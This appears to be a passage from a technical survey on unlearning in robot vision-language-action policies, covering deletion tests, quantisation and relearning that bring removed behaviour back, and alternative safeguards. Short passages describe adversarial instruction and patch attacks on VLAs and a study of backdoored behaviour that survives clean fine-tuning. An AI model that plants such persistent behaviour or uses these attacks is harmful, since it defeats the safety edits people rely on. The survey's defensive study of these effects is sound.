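where $K$ is the number of retrained policies. If an edited policy really were interchangeable with the 19 retrained ones, it would be the most unusual of the 20 only one time in 20. The lowest possible p-value is therefore 1/20, or 0.05. With five retrained policies it would have been 1/6, too high to reject anything by the usual standard, and reaching 0.01 would take 99.

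Every edited ACT policy had p = 0.05, so none was consistent with retraining, not even the redirected policy that succeeded 18 times out of 20.

The p-values can't show which edit came closest, because all of them are at the minimum, but the underlying scores give a rough idea. The retrained policies scored between 0.4 and 3.3, the redirected ones 16 and 18, and the unedited policy 31. The longest runs of gradient ascent scored 57, so they were further from a retrained policy than the unedited policy was. Li and colleagues caution that the scores are not a calibrated ranking, but the gap between 3.3 and 16 is large enough that the rejections were not borderline.

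The test can reject a claim of deletion but cannot confirm one. If an edited policy passed, these three measurements would not have distinguished it from the retrained policies, but a different measurement might.

The test also takes too much computation to run for every request. Nineteen repeats of OpenVLA's final training run would take about 408,000 processor-hours, and a developer able to run even one of them could deploy the retrained model instead. It makes more sense to use the test to vet an unlearning method on policies that take little computation to retrain, before anyone relies on the method for policies that take much more. No study has tested on robots whether a method that passes on a small policy would also work on a large one.

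### What the experiment leaves open

The real-robot results cover one task on one arm. The 30 faulty recordings share a single consistent mistake, which makes the fault easy to see and gives redirection a clear target. Many real deletion requests would involve ordinary recordings from someone who did the task well, so there would be no fault to repair and the success rate would be almost useless as a sign of deletion.

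Li and colleagues tested the versions one after another instead of mixing them, so any drift in the lighting or the arm's calibration during the day may have favoured some versions. An equipment fault and a 29-minute gap also interrupted the session for the unedited ACT policy. The team has published a plan for a randomised experiment over several sessions but has not yet reported results. Drift is unlikely to explain a difference as large as 18 successes against 5, but it could easily explain a difference of one or two.

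All the membership tests rely on the policy's error on a recording. One variant compares the policy's error on each deleted recording with the errors of five retrained policies, so recordings that are hard for every policy don't distort the result. It also flagged all 30 recordings in the redirected ACT policy. But an auditor who examined the weights or internal activations might find traces that these tests miss.

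Nobody has yet applied both checks to VLA-Forget, MoRE or SOUL. Wang and colleagues compared MoRE with retrained policies on task success but not on membership. MoRE belongs to the same family as Li and colleagues' redirection edit, and both change behaviour only at moments when the policy hasn't committed to a course of action. MoRE therefore probably leaves recordings detectable too, but this is an inference.

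In SOUL, Lee and colleagues built the forget set from the policy's own failed rollouts, so there is no retrained reference to compare the resulting policy with. The only meaningful check is how often the fault still occurs.

### How many attempts does it take to rule out a rare harm?

Suppose a developer edits a robot to stop handing over knives blade first, then watches 60 handovers and sees no violation. If the true chance of a violation is $p$ each time and the attempts are independent, the chance of seeing none in $n$ attempts is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which that chance falls to 5%:

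$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.0. Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, an article for surgeons, credits the rule to a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley and recommends it to anyone who might call a technique safe because no patient has yet been harmed.

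| Attempts without a violation | 95% upper bound on the violation rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A robot that completes 60 handovers without offering the blade could therefore still offer it about once in every 20. The cup-carrying results are weaker evidence because each redirected policy had only 20 attempts. Neither policy repeated the swaying and knocking, but the true rate could be as high as 14%. *Physical AI* gives a slightly wider margin for 20 successes in 20 attempts, with a lower bound of 83.2% on the success rate, because it uses a two-sided interval.

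A bound of 0.1% may not be low enough. In a home with three knife handovers a day, it would allow about one blade-first handover a year, or 30 a day across 10,000 such homes.

Reaching even that bound takes a lot of robot time. Li and colleagues capped each attempt at 25 seconds. At that length, with a minute to reset the scene after each attempt, 3,000 attempts would take about 70 hours. A single violation in those attempts would raise the bound to about 0.16%, and the developer would need roughly 4,740 attempts in total, with no further violation, to bring it back to 0.1%. Each new edit would require a new set of attempts, because results for the old weights don't carry over.

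The calculation also assumes that the attempts are independent, which robot trials often aren't. *Physical AI* notes that they can share a setup, an operator or a continuous period of operation. Suppose a developer ran 3,000 attempts from 20 starting positions, and the position completely determined whether the robot misbehaved. The 3,000 attempts would then be no more informative than 20, and the bound would be 14% instead of 0.1%. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* similarly notes that to support a claim about unfamiliar objects, a developer has to count objects rather than attempts.

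Simulation makes it practical to run thousands of attempts, but the resulting bound applies to the simulated robot. *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts* (2023) derives how much confidence in such a bound falls as the simulation departs from reality. To use this correction, a developer still has to estimate the size of that departure, and contact between a gripper and an object is one of the harder things to simulate accurately.

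A developer could find violations faster by concentrating on dangerous situations, for example by placing a hand in the blade's path. A single violation would prove that the behaviour remains. If there were none, the tests still would not give a violation rate for ordinary use, because they would not be a random sample of it. Random sampling, however, can miss a situation that is rare in testing but reliably triggers the behaviour.

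## What can bring a removed behaviour back?

Leftover behaviour is unwanted behaviour that a policy can still produce after unlearning, and a trigger is anything that brings it out, intentionally or not. Some triggers, such as a cup in an unusual place or a reworded request, leave the weights unchanged. Others, such as compressing the model for a smaller computer or training it on a new task, change the model.

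The strongest evidence from robots is that a removed behaviour can return when the starting situation changes. In Liu and colleagues' simulations, some edited policies left a stove off when they began from the usual position but turned it on every time they took over halfway through the task. The evidence on compression is weaker, though one study found that most edited versions of OpenVLA committed more safety violations after it. Further training has been tested only on skills that robots lost by accident. Nearly all the evidence on new wording, camera views and objects comes from unedited policies.

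### A different starting position

Even a strong fault may not appear from every starting position. Before any edit, Li and colleagues' π0.5 policy had learned a faulty swing that knocked over the target object. With the same weights, the swing appeared from 18 of 20 cup positions but not from the other two. Anyone who tested only those two would have judged the policy safe before any unlearning.

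Li and colleagues conclude that the fault depends on the starting state, and that a practical number of robot trials alone cannot rule it out. However, they made only one attempt per position. π0.5 builds each movement from random noise, so a repeat attempt could have ended differently, and the two successes may have been luck. The result is also for the unedited policy. After redirection, none of the failures from the same 20 positions involved the swing.

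If a fault depends on position, repeated trials at the same positions can give false confidence. Suppose an edit leaves the fault at one of 20 positions and a tester picks five of the 20 at random. The tester has a 75% chance of missing the fault. Testing each of the five positions a hundred times doesn't lower that chance if position alone decides whether the fault appears.

A setting in the control software might also act as a trigger. Li and colleagues predicted in writing that changing how often the robot replans would switch the fault on or off, but in a test with 10 attempts, the effect went in the opposite direction and was too small to distinguish from chance.

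### Small errors that lead to unfamiliar states

A robot can also start from a familiar position and drift into an unfamiliar one as small errors change what the camera sees. If each step has a probability $q$ of taking the arm into a state that the edit did not cover, the chance that this happens at least once in $n$ steps is

$$1-(1-q)^n$$

If $q$ is 0.1% and a task takes 300 steps, the chance is 26%. The formula treats steps as independent, but a real robot's errors tend to build on one another.

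Li and colleagues measured how far their redirection edit reached along the faulty recordings. The table gives the average difference, in joint units, between the small ACT policy's planned movements and those of retrained policies, over the steps the robot carries out before replanning. The last column is calculated from the others.

| Part of the faulty recording | Share of frames | Unedited | Redirected | Retrained, from one another | Gap closed |
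|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the arm goes wrong | 46.6% | 4.48 | 4.10 | 2.83 | 23% |
| Where it begins to go wrong | 8.6% | 3.99 | 3.45 | 1.81 | 25% |
| Just afterwards | 7.8% | 13.25 | 7.21 | 2.01 | 54% |
| Last part | 37.0% | 16.51 | 15.90 | 7.27 | 7% |

The edit had almost no effect on the last part. Redirection did hardly better there than ordinary fine-tuning on the correct recordings, which closed 4% of the gap. The last part also barely changed when the team repeated the edit on two policies trained with other random seeds.

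A robot that releases the cup correctly will rarely reach these late states, because in the recordings they follow a mistake. But a slip or a nudge from a passer-by could put the arm in one of them. The robot's planned movements would then differ from a retrained policy's about as much as they did before the edit.

Li and colleagues conclude that the repair holds only in familiar situations and that "deep-state attractors" survive, apparently late states that draw the robot back into the fault. They report no trials that start the robot in such states. They found that none of their measurements on recorded data predicted whether the fault would appear on the real robot. The table therefore shows where the edit didn't reach, but we don't know what the robot would do there.

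The redirected π0.5 may also have had less room for error than a retrained policy. On average, it released the cup with the base of the arm at 14.3°, compared with 15.1° for the retrained policy and 11.3° for the unedited one. Its grasps still varied as widely as the unedited policy's, so it began carrying the cup from a wider range of poses than the retrained policy did. Both differences could make a small error more likely to cause the old fault, although the fault did not occur in 20 attempts.

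Combining edits may not work either. The same paper's conclusion lists "composition fails" among the method's limits but gives no results, so it is unclear which edits the team combined or what went wrong.

### New wording, views and objects

Suppose the technician had built the forget set around one instruction, "bring me the knife", to stop the robot in the shared flat from carrying knives blade first. The edit might have changed only how the policy responds to those words, not how it holds knives in general. If a housemate later said "I need something to cut this bread", the robot could carry the knife blade first again.

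Ranjan and Polyzou's PushT experiment leaves open whether a paraphrased instruction could bring back the removed behaviour. They selected the forget set by its instruction and tested the edited policy with the targeted instructions and with contradictory ones, but report no separate results for paraphrases. They also leave to future research whether VLA-Forget removes the underlying knowledge or mainly stops the policy from acting on it.

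Gong and colleagues' review describes an attack in which minor, plausible changes to an instruction can change the actions an unedited VLA predicts, even though the weights and the robot's controller stay the same. It also covers experiments where a small printed patch in the camera's view greatly reduced a VLA's success. Attackers search for the most damaging change, so these results don't show how often an ordinary rewording or a new poster on the wall would affect a VLA. Making a robot fail also doesn't show that the same method could bring back a particular behaviour.

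An edit tied to an object's appearance could have the same weakness. In one of Ranjan and Polyzou's benchmarks, the behaviour to remove involves a blue object. Weakening the encoder's response to that object may not weaken its response to a turquoise one, or to the same object under yellow light. A new camera angle could also change which visual features the policy relies on. The published results don't include tests of these cases.

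Lee and colleagues tested an edited OpenVLA under changed lighting and backgrounds, and an edited π0.5 in a range of simulated kitchens. The edit corrected 78% of the hallucinations that the original policies had shown at the grasping, carrying and placing stages. But OpenVLA still hallucinated in 44% of rollouts and π0.5 in 22.9%, so the fault appears in ordinary testing without any special trigger.

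The main results average over all the visual conditions, so they don't show whether the fault was more common under some than others. When the policies hallucinated, they gave less weight to the gripper and the target object and more to the background. A cluttered background might therefore make the fault more likely, but Lee and colleagues did not test this.

### How rounding can undo an edit

Quantisation means storing a model's weights with fewer bits so that the model can run on smaller hardware. OpenVLA's seven billion weights take up about 14 GB at 16 bits each and 3.5 GB at 4 bits. The saving matters for a robot that carries its own computer. But 4 bits can represent only 16 values, so the software rounds each weight to one of them.

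Quantisation rounds each weight to the nearest of a set of fixed values, spaced 0.1 apart in this example. The table shows two edits that each lower a weight by 0.02.

| Original weight | Edited weight | Original after rounding | Edited after rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

In the first row, both versions round to 0.2, so the edit disappears. In the second row, the edit moves the value across the midpoint at 0.25, so rounding makes the edit five times as large.

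*QUAIL* (2026), a paper on unlearning in language models, gives the distance between marks as

$$\Delta = \frac{w_{\max}-w_{\min}}{2^N}$$

where $w_{\max}$ and $w_{\min}$ are the largest and smallest weights and $N$ is the number of bits. An 8-bit model has marks 16 times as close together as a 4-bit model, so a small edit is more likely to survive. If a weight is equally likely to lie anywhere between two marks, an edit of size $\delta$, smaller than $\Delta$, changes the stored value with probability $\delta/\Delta$.

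*Forgetting That Sticks* (Sadhu, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) reports typical edits of about 0.000001 per weight in an eight-billion-parameter language model. The closest values in a common 4-bit format were about 0.00084 apart. After rounding to that format, at most about one edited weight in 840 would differ from its value in the unedited model, and the difference would be at least 840 times the size of the original edit. All the other weights would be identical to those of the unedited model stored in the same format.

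The effect also depends on where the developer stores the edit. If they merge a LoRA adapter into the weights before quantising, the rounding also applies to the edit and may erase it. If they quantise only the base model and keep the adapter at 16 bits, the edit isn't rounded, but it now corrects a slightly different model. In Ranjan and Polyzou's procedure, the quantisation test comes before an optional merging step, and they don't specify whether they rounded the adapters as well.

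### OpenVLA after quantisation

Ranjan and Polyzou quantised the edited versions of OpenVLA and measured violations again on Open X-Embodiment. The last column is the difference in percentage points between the 4-bit result and the result before quantisation.

| Method | Before | 8-bit | 4-bit | Change at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLA-Forget | 5% | 6% | 8% | +3 |
| NPO | 8% | 10% | 13% | +5 |
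| SSD | 17% | 19% | 23% | +6 |
| Gradient ascent | 5% | 12% | 16% | +11 |
| SalUn | 12% | 8% | 10% | −2 |

VLA-Forget had the fewest violations at both 8 and 4 bits, but its violations rose by 60% at 4 bits, almost the same as NPO's 63%. Its three-point rise is also no larger than the variation the paper reports between training runs.

SalUn's violations fell after quantisation, but its forgetting score also fell, from 89 to 78 (higher is better). The two measures therefore give conflicting evidence about whether the behaviour came back. Quantisation may have reduced violations by making the policy too clumsy to complete some forbidden actions. Task success after quantisation would help to check this, but the paper doesn't report it.

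According to its abstract, VLA-Forget reduces recovery after quantisation by 55% relative to strong baselines, but that number doesn't follow from the violation rates. At 4 bits, violations increased 40% less with VLA-Forget than with NPO, 50% less than with SSD and 73% less than with gradient ascent. Compared with the average increase for those three baselines, the reduction is 59%, or 40% if SalUn is included. The only individual comparison that matches is with SalUn on the forgetting score, which fell by 5 points for VLA-Forget and 11 for SalUn. That is weak support for the claim, because SalUn's violations went down.

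The paper also doesn't give the unedited policy's violation rate, so readers can't calculate what share of the removed behaviour returned. If that rate was 50%, the edit removed 45 percentage points and quantisation brought back 3 of them, or 7%. If it was 10%, the edit removed 5 points and quantisation brought back 3 of them, or 60%.

### Quantisation in language models

Zhang, Wang and colleagues drew attention to this problem in 2024 with *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*. According to Sadhu and colleagues, the paper found that 4-bit quantisation could restore up to 83% of the supposedly forgotten knowledge. Later results vary much more.

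Sadhu and colleagues tested six unlearning methods on questions about hazardous biology. Where gradient-based methods had produced real forgetting, 4-bit quantisation raised accuracy again by roughly 5 to 7 percentage points. Other methods seemed to withstand quantisation, but mainly because they had lowered accuracy so little, by an average of 1.6 points across 94 experiments. A small change after quantisation is therefore evidence that an edit withstands it only if the edit had worked beforehand.

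Their own method edits only about 3% of the weights and enlarges any change too small to survive rounding. After quantisation, accuracy on the hazardous questions fell by a further 4 points. Enlarging millions of small changes could affect a robot's movements unpredictably, and a test on a VLA would have to measure those effects.

Rounding the weights of adapters can also bring back removed facts. In *DurableUn*, Khan and Sohel (2026) trained adapters to remove facts about fictitious authors from a language model, then simulated 4-bit rounding of the adapter weights. Rounding raised accuracy on the forgotten questions from 2.8% to 26.2% when the facts had been removed with gradient ascent, but only from 1.1% to 5.1% with SalUn. SalUn's accuracy after rounding averaged 10% over three random seeds, including the one used for these figures. When they merged the adapters into the model and quantised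 it in a standard 4-bit format, the forgotten facts did not return.

The 8-bit simulation probably damaged the model, so its results are weak evidence for their claim that 8-bit rounding is harmless. They base this claim on every method scoring 0% on the forgotten questions after rounding, but that includes methods that had hardly unlearned anything and scored 58% to 64% before it. The cause may be that the simulation used one scale for all the weights, whereas the 4-bit version used a separate scale for each row.

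Khan and Sohel propose including the effect of rounding in the unlearning objective. This kept accuracy on the forgotten questions at about 4% after 4-bit rounding, but accuracy on the questions the model was supposed to retain fell to about 5%, compared with 52% for gradient ascent. An equivalent robot policy would no longer do the forbidden task because it could barely do any task.

Other methods have held up better. *KUDA* (2026) reports that its forgetting largely survived both 8-bit and 4-bit quantisation, with some loss of general ability at 4 bits. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) reports mixed results. At 4 bits, the score for remaining knowledge of forgotten news articles rose from 19.4 to 28.8, but the score for forgotten books fell from 30.9 to 25.5. The outcome evidently depends on the method, the data and how the developer rounds the weights. It is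 safest to repeat the tests on the exact compressed model that the robot will run.

### Relearning during later training

Relearning is the return of a removed behaviour when someone trains the edited model further. The new training data don't have to show that behaviour. Suppose a customer fine-tunes the edited knife-carrying robot on handing over wooden spoons, bowl end first. The recordings are harmless, but the wrist turns the same way as it did when the robot offered knives blade first. For one small training step of size $\eta$,

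$$\Delta \log \pi_\theta(a_{\text{old}}\mid o,\ell) \approx \eta\; g_{\text{old}}\cdot g_{\text{new}}$$

where $a_{\text{old}}$ is the removed movement. The vector $g_{\text{old}}$ shows how each weight would have to change to make that movement more likely, and $g_{\text{new}}$ does the same for the new recordings. If the two largely agree, training on spoons also makes the blade-first handover more likely. If they are unrelated, it has little effect at first.

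An edit is probably easier to reverse if it leaves most of the original computation in place. Sadhu and colleagues distinguish between removing the circuit for some knowledge and keeping the circuit but redirecting its output in a later layer. Models edited in either way can pass the same behavioural tests, but Sadhu and colleagues argue that a little fine-tuning, a rephrased prompt or quantisation can restore the redirected model's old output.

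One proposed check for whether a circuit survives an edit measures how much each connection contributes to the forgotten answers before and after the edit. A score near 0 means the circuit is intact, and a score near 1 means little of its original role remains. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* cites a growing number of studies in which simple processing or lightweight attacks recovered knowledge that a language model was supposed to have lost.

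No published robot study appears to have tested whether a deliberately unlearned behaviour returns after the policy is fine-tuned on ordinary data. The closest evidence comes from robots that lose earlier skills as they learn tasks one after another.

*Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) tested how quickly forgotten skills come back. The researchers trained π0 on a sequence of simulated LIBERO tasks. When they kept very few examples of earlier tasks, its performance on those tasks dropped sharply. They then took the vision-language part of the model after it had been trained on the next task, and trained on the earlier task again. Depending on the group of tasks, π0 regained its best earlier success rate in 6.2% to 10.5% of the original training steps. A small policy with no pretraining needed between 33% and 187%.

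These results show that a VLA can seem to have lost a skill while keeping much of what the skill requires. The researchers retrained π0 on the full set of demonstrations for the lost task, so the results don't show that a removed behaviour would return during unrelated training. Deliberate unlearning may also damage a skill more than learning something else does. The retrained model had also been trained on more tasks than the original model had at the same stage, which could partly explain how quickly it relearned the lost one.

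In the same experiments, when π0 trained on new tasks without any old examples, its success on earlier tasks in one group fell by an average of 70 percentage points. Keeping 1,000 samples from each earlier task, about 20% of the data, prevented almost all of that loss. Developers use this technique, called experience replay, to preserve skills, but if the stored samples include recordings from the forget set, later training could restore the behaviour that the edit removed. Removing the behaviour therefore also requires deleting the forget set from every replay store.

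Putting back an older component can also partly restore a lost skill. The researchers combined the vision-language part from one stage of training with the action-producing part from another. These hybrids performed worse on the earlier task than the original model but better than the fully updated one. A software update that accidentally reinstates an old component could likewise partly restore behaviour removed from an edited policy. If the whole edit is in a separate adapter, loading the base model without the adapter undoes the edit completely.

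Results on LIBERO may overstate how well VLAs retain old skills. *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?* (2026) points out that developers often include standard benchmarks in pretraining, so apparent retention may come from that earlier exposure. The same paper found severe forgetting when models were simply trained on real-world demonstrations of one task after another. A behaviour that a robot learned only from one customer's recordings might therefore return less easily than one that also appears in the base model's training data.

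Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) found in *Inject Once Survive Later* that some behaviour an attacker plants in a VLA survives later training on clean data. Other planted behaviour largely fades. An attacker can design a behaviour to last, so these cases don't show how behaviour left over from ordinary demonstrations would respond to the same training.

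## When are other safeguards better than unlearning?

Unlearning is most useful when retraining costs too much and no simpler safeguard covers the problem. Often one of four alternatives works better: retraining on filtered data, keeping personal data in a separate part of the system, training the policy to behave safely, or limiting the robot's actions with controls outside the model.

| Safeguard | What it guarantees | Main cost | Best suited to |
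|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining on filtered data | The removed recordings have no influence on the newly trained weights | Computation, and the work of finding the recordings | Withdrawn recordings, flawed demonstrations and some shortcuts |
| A separate adapter for each user | Deleting the adapter restores the base model exactly | Planning before training, and less sharing of what users teach | Private information |
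| Safety training | Nothing about a single attempt, though violations become rarer on average | Millions of simulated steps, and a way to score harm | Unsafe behaviour |
| Limits outside the model | Caps on speed, force or position, as long as the sensors and hardware work | Slower work and extra equipment | Hard impacts and entry into forbidden areas |

### Making retraining cheaper

SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated) training reduces the computation needed for later deletions. Suppose a developer splits 1,000 demonstrations into 20 shards of 50 and trains a separate model on each. Each model takes in its shard in slices of a few recordings, and the developer saves the weights before each new slice. If someone withdraws a recording from the fourth slice of shard 7, the developer loads the weights saved before that slice and continues training without the withdrawn recording.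 The other 19 models never used the recording, so they need no change. To produce an answer, the system runs all 20 models and takes a majority vote.

This is exact unlearning, because the affected model restarts from a point before the recording had any influence. In *Machine Unlearning*, Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019) tested it on classifiers, with the training data split into 20 shards of 50 slices each. It was 4.63 times as fast as full retraining for 8 deletions from a dataset of purchases, and 2.45 times as fast for 18 deletions from a dataset of house-number photographs. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. On ImageNet, a much harder set of photographs, the method was only 1.36 times as fast for 39 deletions, and accuracy fell by 19 points because each model had too little data to learn from. Starting from a pretrained model cut that loss to about two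 points, which is encouraging for VLAs because fine-tuning already starts from one.

The saving depends on where a person's recordings are. If 40 recordings from one person land in 20 shards at random, the expected number of shards to retrain is

$$20\left[1-\left(\tfrac{19}{20}\right)^{40}\right]\approx 17.4$$

If all 40 are in the same shard, the developer retrains only that shard's model. Bourtoule and colleagues similarly suggest arranging the data by who is likely to request deletion, if the developer knows this.

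Majority voting is a poor fit for robots. If half the models steer an arm to the left of a vase and half to the right, averaging their movements sends it into the vase. *Machine Unlearning in Learned Databases* (2023) had to design new ways of combining the models' outputs for database tasks where a vote made no sense. Twenty copies of OpenVLA would also need about 280 GB of memory. Twenty adapters on one shared base would need far less, but the robot would still have to compute 20 answers for every movement. The developer also has to set up SISA before training, so it can't help with an existing model.

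### Finding the demonstrations to remove

SISA assumes that the developer knows which recordings to delete. Data attribution estimates which recordings contributed to a behaviour. Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *CUPID*, use it to rank demonstrations by their effect on a robot's success. The developer runs the trained policy $m$ times and gives each rollout $i$ a result $R_i$, which is 1 for success and −1 for failure. A demonstration $\xi$ then gets the score

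$$\Psi(\xi)=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}R_i\,G_i(\xi)$$

where $G_i(\xi)$ estimates how much more likely the policy would become to repeat the movements in rollout $i$ if the demonstration counted for slightly more in training. It adds up the effect of every recorded step on every step of the rollout, then divides by the rollout's length. CUPID calculates this from gradients, without retraining the policy for each demonstration. A demonstration that mainly encouraged the movements in failed rollouts gets a negative score, and the developer removes the lowest-scoring ones and retrains.

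In one of the tests, a real robot arm had to pull a book off a shelf, horizontally if nothing lay on top of it and vertically if another book did. The demonstrations showed both motions equally often, but the horizontal pull usually appeared with a white background. The policy learned to use the background as a shortcut. In front of white, it often pulled horizontally even when there was a book on top, and the top book fell. The policy succeeded in 44% of 25 attempts. After CUPID filtered the data and the team retrained the policy, success rose to 84%.

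All the demonstrations were successful, and CUPID worked by rebalancing them, much like deleting 80 of the 90 "left" recordings in the two-cups example. The result is therefore consistent with that example, where no single recording was at fault. CUPID found the overrepresented group without anyone having to name the background as the cue.

CUPID also improved a policy that always failed. In another task, two thirds of the demonstrations slid a bin under a shelf and one third lifted it there. The researchers then shifted the weight inside the bin so that sliding no longer worked, and the success rate fell to zero. Filtering raised it to 84–88% by favouring the lifting demonstrations. A rival method that learns to distinguish successful from failed rollouts could not run because there were no successes to learn from.

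The method can only trace a failure that occurs in a rollout. It also measures success, so a rollout in which the robot hits someone's hand but still delivers the cup counts as a good result unless the developer changes how $R_i$ is set. Calculating the scores for a whole dataset takes about as much computation as training the policy, though a small policy may be enough for this step, since data selected using one also improved π0's fine-tuning. Filtering can also make a policy worse. In one simulated task, removing almost any demonstration lowered success.

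For a privacy request, the scores are irrelevant. The recording has to go even if it was the most helpful one in the dataset.

### Keeping personal data in an adapter

If a robot stores everything it learned from one user in that user's own adapter, the operator can delete the adapter file, which removes the learned behaviour more cleanly than any approximate edit. At OpenVLA's size, an adapter with 1.4% of the parameters takes up about 0.2 GB, so storing one for each member of a household is practical. But other people's robots don't benefit from what the user taught this one.

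Deletion reaches only what training put in that adapter. Suppose Nadia's adapter adds $B_1A_1$ to the base weights $W$, and the robot later trains a second adapter for her housemate while hers is still active:

$$W' = W + B_1A_1 + B_2A_2$$

Deleting $B_1A_1$ leaves $W + B_2A_2$. If the manufacturer also used Nadia's recordings to train the base model, their influence remains in $W$. The second adapter may contain some of her habits too, as other users' corrections did in Pathak and Krishna's simulations. To prevent this, the operator has to train each adapter from the same base with the others switched off. Merging an adapter into the base weights also ends the separation, unless someone keeps a clean copy of the base.

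An adapter doesn't control who can use it. Anyone who loads the file can run the robot and watch the preferences that personalisation reveals.

### Locking preferences behind a key

Christie and colleagues designed PRoP to stop one user from seeing another's preferences. Each user has a key, such as a password converted into a string of bits. A small network, the key encoder, turns the key $k$ into a list of multipliers $\delta(k)$ between −1 and 1, and the policy uses them to rescale the signals inside one or more of its layers:

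$$z_{\text{next}} = f\bigl(W\,\mathrm{diag}(\delta(k))\,z + b\bigr)$$

Here $z$ is the list of signals entering the layer, $W$ and $b$ are the layer's weights, and $f$ is its usual nonlinear function. If a unit adds two signals of 2 and 1, the total is 3 without a key. With a key that multiplies the signals by 0.5 and −1, the total is 0, and the effect of this change on later layers can lead the robot to make a different sandwich.

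Training also has to cover wrong keys. There are too many to try them all, so Christie and colleagues use a sample. The policy must produce the personal behaviour when given the correct key, and the general behaviour when given a random key, a key that differs from the correct one by only a few bits, or no key at all. Without the near misses in training, an almost correct key might reveal part of the user's order.

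In simulation, averaged over 100 runs, PRoP generally matched or beat two conventional designs, with the clearest advantage on keys one bit away from the correct one. In a test with images of handwritten digits, performance held steady up to about 16 users per network and then declined. In the sandwich study with 12 people, PRoP had the best average score for giving the right person the right order, but its lead was not statistically significant against every alternative.

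PRoP locks a preference without deleting it. The personal behaviour is spread through weights that all users share, so there is no separate file to remove, and destroying the user's copy of the key leaves those weights unchanged. Christie and colleagues chose to imitate encryption rather than use it because a fully encrypted network could run up to ten million times slower. The sandwich study used 32-bit keys, of which there are about 4.3 billion. Someone who had the weights and the key encoder and could test a million keys a second would try them all in about 72 minutes. This is a calculation, and no one has reported such an attack. Longer keys would rule out this kind of search if users didn't choose guessable passwords.

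A key therefore suits housemates who share a robot. For someone who may later withdraw consent, a separate adapter is better.

### Training the policy to avoid harm

Safety training can deal with unsafe behaviour that no recording shows. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeVLA*, let a simulated robot practise in computer-generated homes and penalised it for unsafe events. They treat safety as a budget:

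$$\max_\theta J(\theta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad C_i(\theta)\le b_i$$

$J$ is the expected reward for doing the task, $C_i$ the expected total cost of hazard type $i$, and $b_i$ the most that cost may be. Each violation costs 1. During training, the method converts the budget into a price $\lambda$, which it subtracts from the reward for every violation and adjusts as it goes:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\bigl(0,\;\lambda+\alpha\,(C-b)\bigr)$$

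where $\alpha$ sets the size of the adjustment. If the robot goes over budget, violations become more expensive. Once it is under budget, the price falls and training can concentrate on the task. In the researchers' tests, this worked better than any fixed penalty that kept the robot within the same budget.

The robot practised with five kinds of hazard: tight corners, obstacles that had moved out of view, fragile objects near the target, precariously placed objects and dangerous equipment such as a hot stove. The comparison policy, FLaRe, started from the same kind of model but was rewarded only for completing tasks. The table gives success rates and the average cost per attempt.

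| Task | FLaRe: success | FLaRe: cost | SafeVLA: success | SafeVLA: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find an object | 82.2% | 12.36 | 86.5% | 1.85 |
| Pick up an object | 91.2% | 7.08 | 92.8% | 0.37 |
| Find it and pick it up | 60.5% | 43.36 | 63.7% | 8.08 |

Across the three tasks, total cost fell by 84% and success rose slightly. The robot also stayed fairly safe when it could not succeed. On tasks designed to be impossible, SafeVLA's average cost was 2.20, compared with 71.68 for FLaRe, largely because FLaRe kept colliding with things. By contrast, policies edited through unlearning have often failed clumsily.

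Violations continued, however, and the objective permits them. Zhang and colleagues limited the average safety cost per attempt to 20% of FLaRe's, which a robot could meet with many harmless attempts and an occasional bad one. *ShieldVLA* (2026) attributes the remaining violations in such methods to this reliance on average cost. It instead estimates the set of situations from which the robot can still avoid harm. The policy pursues the task when well inside that set and switches to recovery near its edge. Across five benchmarks, this reduced safety cost by an average of 57% compared with SafeVLA.

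Someone also has to foresee the hazards. When Zhang and colleagues trained in simple rooms without the five hazards, the violation score for finding an object rose from 1.85 to 5.01. They report that the full training also reduced violations of five new rules, such as not knocking over objects, from 11.14 to 0.53. But the original rules already covered at least 95% of what the new ones flagged, so the result is weak evidence that the robot would avoid an unfamiliar danger. They also published videos of a policy running on a real robot, but gave no success or violation rates for it.

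The training took 15 to 25 million simulated steps on eight H100 graphics processors. Practising on a real robot would be slow and dangerous, because the robot learns by making mistakes. *SafeDojo* (2026) tries to reduce that problem by using generated video of what would happen next to predict harm.

Safety training changes which movements the policy prefers. Its objective doesn't remove the influence of particular recordings, so private details and the ability to make the dangerous movement can stay in the weights. Later fine-tuning without the penalty might make that movement common again, although Zhang and colleagues didn't test this. Safety training would help with a shortcut only if the practice scenes included cases where the misleading cue no longer matched the right action, and the wrong action was penalised.

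### Speed, force and emergency stops

A limit outside the model still applies if an edit fails, because a separate controller checks the policy's commands or the arm's actual motion and slows or stops the arm when they exceed it. Slowing the arm is particularly effective because impact energy depends on the square of speed. A 4 kg mass has 2 joules of kinetic energy at 1 metre per second and 0.125 joules at 0.25 metres per second.

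ISO 10218, the international safety standard for industrial robots, was revised in 2025. Part 1 covers the robot, and Part 2 covers how a company installs and uses it. The standard deals with emergency stops, protective stops that sensors can trigger, and limits on where the arm may go. It also sets out ways for robots to work near people, including limiting power and force so that contact stays below a threshold for the body part the robot might hit, and monitoring the distance to a person so that the robot stops in time.

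Suppose a person walks towards an arm at 1.6 metres per second while the arm moves towards them at 1 metre per second. If the system takes 0.1 seconds to react and 0.3 seconds to brake steadily, the person covers 0.64 metres and the arm 0.25 metres. The stop has to be triggered when they are at least 0.89 metres apart, plus a margin for sensor error. Few kitchens have that much space, so a household robot would often have to move slowly. Household robots also fall outside the scope of ISO 10218, which covers industrial robots. ISO 13482, which covers personal care robots, is a closer fit.

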